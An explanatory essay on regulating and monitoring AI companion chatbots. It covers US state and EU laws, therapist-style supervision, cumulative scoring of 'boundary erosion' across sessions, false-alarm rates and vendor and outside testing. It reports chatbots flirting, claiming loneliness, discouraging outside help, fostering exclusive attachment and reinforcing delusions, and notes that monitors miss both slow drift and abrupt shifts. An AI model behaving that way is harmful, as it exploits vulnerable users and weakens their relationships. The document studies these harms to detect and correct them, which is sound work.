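By September 2026 twelve states had laws on AI companions: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. Washington's law requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age, while several other states require this only for minors. Connecticut's law forbids a company from offering minors a chatbot if the company can foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

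California and New York have since added the laws in the table. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California's law was signed on 10 September. It had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot, and larger ones must have independent auditors check their compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032.

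The European Union may follow with the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026, which would bar chatbots open to minors from simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. The proposal covers general chatbots as well as companions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*). Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that companies would have to predict when attachment becomes dependence, a change that may take months and may happen differently at 10 and at 17.

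A therapist's duties begin when someone becomes a client, whatever their age, but most of the strict duties in these laws apply only to people under 18. If the woman whose mother has died is 45 and has passed an age check, New York's new law doesn't limit what a companion may say to her, but a 16-year-old who uses the same system only for chemistry homework gets all twelve protections.

Age is much easier to define than a role, and few legislators will vote against protecting children. But Leimgruber's criticism of church rules for "vulnerable adults" applies here too, because a healthy adult can become dependent during the conversations.

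A law could avoid defining roles by applying some rules to every service. No legitimate service, whether a tutor or an AI girlfriend, needs to make users feel guilty for leaving, tell them to keep secrets from their families or time its offers to their grief. Rules about affection, praise and romance depend on what the person came for, so it makes more sense to vary those by age and product.

### Vague terms, free speech and age checks

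New York's law prohibits flattery without defining it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that such wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Her organisation cites the example of a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," according to Brinsa in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). A child who has just reported abuse might badly need to hear those words.

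The vagueness could be expensive. The law covers features that produce forbidden output "at any point" during an interaction, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Suppose that a chatbot sends a million replies a day to minors in New York, that one in 10,000 contains flattery, and that a court counts each one:

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a day

A court might instead treat the design as a single violation. Until a court decides, a cautious company may make its chatbot colder with everyone under 18, including a child in distress. California's standard of reasonable measures reduces this risk, because a company that tests its model carefully has a defence if an occasional reply goes wrong. But the standard also makes it harder to punish a company whose precautions look adequate but fail in practice.

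New York's rule on memory has a similar problem. It bars chatbots from using what a minor said about health, well-being or personal matters more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The Future of Privacy Forum, again according to Brinsa, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The chatbot might not be allowed to warn the child. The same rule could prevent it from using what a teenager said about suicide the night before.

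California turns off long-term memory for children by default, with an exception for their safety, and the European proposal does the same. This is clearly better than turning it off without that exception. Memory may matter less to attachment than lawmakers assume, since it didn't make the chatbot more engaging in the British trial.

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says that New York's vague wording raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. The objection is stronger for some provisions than for others. New York prohibits a chatbot from presenting anything to a minor as its personal opinion, even on request, so it could not tell a 17-year-old which of two poems it prefers. It's hard to see what harm this prevents. A ban on asking a child to pay to keep a relationship going should be easier to defend, because it restricts a sales tactic. The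 comparison with therapists gives these rules only a little support, because therapists accept limits on what they say to clients when they take a licence, and software companies have not taken one.

Businesses also object to the breadth of New York's law. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version would cover homework tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final version exempts tools for research, efficiency or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. That condition is reasonable, because people confide in general assistants far more often than in dedicated companions. The law's coverage is less of a problem than rules that treat a tutor's friendly remark like a jealous companion's plea.

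To offer adults the features that New York prohibits for minors, a company has to check every user's age and can't just take an adult's word for it. An adult who wants to talk about an affair may not want to identify himself first, so the law requires at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that lets him stay anonymous. Anyone who declines the check gets the version for minors. Declining is therefore a crude way for adults to choose firmer boundaries, although few will think of it that way.

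California uses a less intrusive system, in which the phone or computer's operating system passes the user's age bracket to the app. A company that doesn't want to determine ages can give all users the children's protections instead. In a technology policy think tank's report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes age checks for all users, as well as time limits and content restrictions. Ambrose proposes letting parents mark a device as a child's, so that only children's devices send a signal.

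That would protect adults' privacy better than New York's approach, but it depends on parents knowing that their children need protection. Galissaire's *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of French families in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general AI tools at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Among AI users that age, 14% said they confided in it.

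## How can boundary erosion be detected and corrected?

A rule against flirting with users or making them feel guilty does little good if nobody notices when a chatbot starts to break it. Therapists have the same problem, because only the therapist and client know what happens in a session, and either may have reasons to keep quiet. Their professions rely mainly on colleagues, self-examination and complaints to detect violations. A chatbot company has the advantage of a transcript, but users who confided in the chatbot may not want anyone to read it.

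### How therapists check themselves and each other

Many therapists regularly discuss their cases with a supervisor or colleague, a practice called consultation. According to *Prevention of Boundary Violations* in Psychiatric Times, a colleague who has followed a therapist's work for some time can more easily notice a change in how the therapist treats a patient. The therapist may also start to imagine the colleague's reaction during sessions. The article suggests that therapists tell their consultant anything they feel they must hide from that person.

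Consultation fails if the therapist doesn't want it to work. He can choose a friend who will approve of everything, or leave out the important part. One therapist who was regularly having sex with a patient told his consultant only about "struggles with countertransference".

Self-assessment has the same weakness. Schoener recommends the Exploitation Index, which Epstein and Simon developed for clinicians to evaluate how well they maintain boundaries. *Confronting Risky Temptations in Professional Practice* lists warning signs, partly based on their work, and notes that many are normal human reactions. A list like this may help a therapist who hasn't realised that one patient's sessions always run over, but it probably won't help one who has realised and has an excuse ready.

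Complaints boards usually act only after someone reports a problem. *Combining rules and dialogue* (Kröger, van Baarle and colleagues, 2022) notes that Dutch disciplinary tribunals handled 90 complaints about sexual behaviour between licensed health professionals and clients from 2015 to 2020, half of them from mental health care. It also cites research in which 38–52% of professionals knew a colleague who had been sexually involved with a client. This suggests that colleagues often know about cases that never reach a tribunal, though the percentages aren't a rate of misconduct, because several people may know about the same colleague.

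### Does any of this prevent misconduct?

*The prevention of psychotherapist sexual misconduct* (1992) recommended clear guidelines and careful attention to small boundary violations before they escalate. Gabbard had similar hopes but later lost much of his confidence in education. According to Psychiatric News, some of the offenders sent to him had good reputations and no history of ethics problems. Common excuses were that only sex could prevent a patient's suicide, or that therapist and patient had found true love, unrelated to transference. Gabbard now thinks the most effective prevention is regular consultation with a respected colleague.

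He may be too pessimistic about education. He saw the clinicians for whom it had failed, while those it had kept from going as far as a first hug would have had no reason to see him. His confidence in consultation also rests on clinical experience, not a trial. Lampe and colleagues found little training or practical guidance on non-sexual boundaries, so many doctors have hardly been taught about them.

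Kröger and colleagues interviewed 16 Dutch regulators, policy advisers, health professionals and other experts about mental health and disability care. The interviewees agreed that organisations need clear rules, but most thought prohibition alone could create taboos. One organisation had banned all relationships, even between employees, and separated men and women by department. A policy adviser called this "a rather desperate attempt" and said it made the taboo even bigger. Staff who can't talk about being attracted to a client can't get help before they act on the attraction, so the interviewees wanted teams to discuss such feelings regularly and managers to set an example. The study reports experts' opinions and didn't measure whether violations fell.

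The advice about organisations is the most relevant to AI. A chatbot has no feelings of attraction to confess, but an employee may notice that a new version flirts more and keeps people online longer. Whether she reports it probably depends on how she expects her managers to react.

### Signals that build up over weeks

The table lists seven signals of boundary erosion that a company could measure across a chatbot's sessions, with an innocent explanation for each.

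| Signal | What to count | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Replies that present the chatbot as the only one who understands | The line belongs to a story the user is writing |
| Romance after a support role | Flirting in a relationship that began with advice | The user has openly asked for a romance |
| Claims of need | Replies in which the chatbot is lonely, hurt or waiting | The user started a joke about it |
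| Discouraging outside help | Replies that turn the user against a partner, friend, therapist or minister | The partner is violent |
| Hours of use | A rise above the person's usual time | A deadline, or a broken leg |
| Late-night use | Sessions that move into hours when the person used to be offline | A night shift or a new baby |
| Claims of revelation | Messages from either side saying that the user has a divine mission | The user's religion teaches that everyone has one |

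The first four signals appear in the chatbot's replies. They deserve the most weight because a company can correct its product without deciding whether a user is unwell. Supervision of therapists likewise focuses on the therapist's conduct.

Several signs of boundary erosion together are more worrying than one. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes people who showed two, saying that the chatbot understood them better than any human had and that it was explaining the secrets of the universe to them.

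Hours of use alone are a poor measure of dependence. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, dependence showed in what users gave up. One was using a companion almost every day "while giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". An app can record the hours, but it would have to ask about missed homework. Another user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable, which would not appear in the chat log unless the user mentioned it later.

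It also matters whether a person's reliance is growing. Nguyen and colleagues observed that dependence often appeared as people turning more and more to a companion for reassurance or help with personal difficulties. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that this can happen to people who never sought a companion. Its participants preferred humans for emotional support at first, but routine use of AI can shift such preferences. Companies therefore need to watch for these signals in general assistants too.

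### Why a filter on single messages misses slow change

A simple safety filter checks each message separately for forbidden content. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that a message can seem harmless while the pattern within or across conversations is more concerning. The same words can also be fine in one relationship and wrong in another. A customer of a romance app has paid to hear "I've missed you", but if an assistant writes it to a husband who came for help with an apology, the assistant's role has changed. A filter that checks only those three words can't detect that change.

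A cumulative score solves part of this problem by carrying something forward from each session. Engineers use the method, called CUSUM, to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment. The formula is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here *x*(*t*) is a score from 0 to 1 for the boundary signals in session *t*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary friendliness. *S*(*t*) is the running total, which starts at zero and never falls below it. The table applies the formula to a shortened version of the husband's five months, with *k* = 0.2 and an alarm threshold of 0.9. All the numbers are illustrative.

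| Session | What the chatbot does | *x*(*t*) | *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps him word an apology | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Jokes with him about being his night-time friend | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Writes that it looks forward to their talks | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Returns his flirting | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Writes that it understands him better than his wife does | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The cumulative score triggers the alarm at session five. A filter that flagged only sessions above 0.7 would have missed all of the husband's sessions. Lowering that limit to 0.4 would catch him at session four, one session earlier than the cumulative score, but it would also flag everyone who has a single emotional evening. One session at 0.7 raises the cumulative score from zero to 0.5, and five ordinary sessions at 0.1 bring it back to zero.

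With these settings, one session can add at most 0.8 to the score, so even the worst session can't set off the alarm if the total was zero beforehand. This is a serious gap because, in tests of counselling limits, chatbots more often went straight from refusing to complying than changed gradually. A company would also need to check individual messages.

A pause can also make the score misleading. When Susan became upset, her pastor apologised and stopped touching her for a while, then began again. A few sessions without incident during such a pause would return the total to zero, so a monitor should also keep a record of earlier peaks.

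### False alarms

Suppose a woman enjoys an affectionate companion and all her sessions score 0.3. Each session adds 0.1 to her total, so the alarm goes off at the ninth, although nothing has changed. The company could avoid this false alarm by setting *k* according to each person's first few weeks, but it would then miss someone who was dependent from the first day.

A bigger difficulty is that serious dependence seems to be rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show potential signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. What concerns OpenAI is exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Suppose that a monitor catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 who show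 such signs and 9,985 of the others:

1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 0.12

Only about one in eight of the imagined monitor's alarms would be correct. OpenAI compares its own detection to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. By September 2026, more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At that scale, the monitor would produce about ten million false alarms a week. No company could have clinicians review them all, so the first response to an alarm has to be harmless to someone who didn't need it.

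Experts also disagree about what makes a good reply. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. A company that trains a monitor on such ratings will build their disagreements into it.

### What companies and outside testers do now

OpenAI includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes tests with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. The score is the share of the model's replies that complied with OpenAI's policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1% on emotional reliance and the previous ChatGPT model 98.9%, which OpenAI treats as comparable.

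A high score per reply can hide a much worse result per conversation. If every reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one bad reply among 20 would be:

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 0.55

Previous model: 1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 0.20

Bad replies probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real figures should be lower. OpenAI also made the test difficult on purpose, and it saw no increase in bad replies about emotional reliance when it tried the new model with real users. Even so, publishing the share of conversations with at least one breach would be more useful. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still included these changing conversations in October. It also included MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts to cover everyday difficulties as well as emergencies.

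Before releasing a model, OpenAI also tests it on real conversations with identifying details removed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the new model rewrites only the last reply. The material is realistic, but the method can't show whether the new model would drift, because an older model wrote the earlier replies.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a cumulative score is the "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). In tests spanning several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it's hard to tell how many unsafe replies remain. The notes cover only those two dangers. OpenAI mentions biology and cyber safety as possible extensions,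 but not emotional reliance, so the husband's five months would probably not produce any notes.

Outside testers have also concentrated on crises. In August 2026 Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 AI model versions. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Transluce published a template of its agreements with the companies, which helps readers judge whether a company could have told it only part of the story, as the therapist did with his consultant.

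An outside tester may also judge a product more harshly than its maker does. In OpenAI's difficult tests for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1% on emotional reliance. Two months later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and found that it had failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). OpenAI and Common Sense Media may not have tested the same behaviour.

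Incident reports can reveal harm that test designers didn't think of, much as complaints do for therapists. Many known cases come from journalists, or from researchers who collected the chat logs of people who had come to harm. A useful report of boundary erosion would include the early, ordinary sessions as well as the worst message, to show how the relationship changed. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* found that only a small group of users had highly emotional conversations. Averages can hide such a group, which is another reason to collect individual cases.

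### What to do when the alarm goes off

Most alarms will be false, so a company should begin with a mild response and go further only if the signals continue:

1. The chatbot names the change and restates its role.
2. The company stops the flirting or claims of need, if necessary by moving the conversation to a model that keeps its limits better. OpenAI already moves some sensitive conversations to safer models.
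3. The app asks how the user is sleeping and whether he is seeing other people, and suggests someone he could talk to.
4. A trained person reviews the conversations, with the user's permission unless someone is in immediate danger.
5. If alarms rise among many users after an update, the company withdraws the update.

The first step in correcting boundary erosion follows clinical practice. *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* describes boundary crossings that led to productive work in therapy. In one case, a therapist burdened her patient with news of her sick mother, then asked how he felt about it. *A practical approach to boundaries in psychotherapy* (2008) lists nine steps for a therapist to take after a crossing has had negative effects.

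That therapist took responsibility for the lapse, and a chatbot should do the same. It could tell the husband that it had started flirting with him instead of helping with his marriage, that this was a mistake, and that it would like to go back to helping with the apology he wanted to write. If it told him he had become too attached, it would be blaming him for its own replies.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of repair works with chatbots. It might, because the model bases later replies on a conversation that now contains a clear statement of its limits. But a model can apologize gracefully and then start flirting again, so the company should judge the repair by what the chatbot writes over the next ten sessions.

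A badly handled correction can also hurt users. Nguyen and colleagues found that people used to a particular kind of affection could be upset when their companion's behaviour changed. The second step should therefore come with an explanation, and it shouldn't end the romance for an adult who chose a romantic companion and shows no other signs of trouble.

The fifth step could do the most good. Any single alarm is probably wrong, but if thousands more than usual go off in the week after an update, the update is the likely cause. The company then has to be willing to withdraw the update, even though it may also have increased use. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes that regulators require companies to exclude emotional support conversations from their engagement metrics, which would make that decision easier.

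### The privacy cost of reading intimate conversations

According to Psychiatric Times, privacy is why the professions will never be able to monitor therapy reliably. Patients need to speak without worrying about the effect on the rest of their lives. Many people tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, and some will stop if they learn that a reviewer might read their conversations. Those with the most to hide, such as a woman whose husband is violent, may also have the greatest need to talk.

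Religious confession is a harder case. The Catholic Church has no supervisor listening in the confessional because it values the secrecy of confession above the protection a witness would give. A company that monitors a confessional chatbot puts that protection above secrecy, and its users should know before they begin that they are being monitored.

Scoring conversations for boundary erosion also creates records that could be used against users. A note that a mother is emotionally dependent on a chatbot could appear in a custody dispute, whether or not it is true. OpenAI's safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good but still allows for mistakes about whether someone is suicidal. Removing names gives limited protection, since a detailed confession can identify the person who made it.

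A company can reduce these drawbacks by calculating the score automatically, storing the number without the text, deleting it after a few weeks, letting the user see it, and not using it for advertising or training. It can also score only the chatbot's replies, though this makes the monitor less accurate, because a flirtatious reply means something different if the user asked for a romance.

Tests with simulated users don't reveal anyone's private information, so developers should rely on them as much as possible before releasing a model. Some monitoring of real users is still needed, because no simulation yet resembles five months of a real marriage. A married user might not mind a message at session five that points out the flirting, but he would probably object strongly if a stranger had read about the affair he nearly had.
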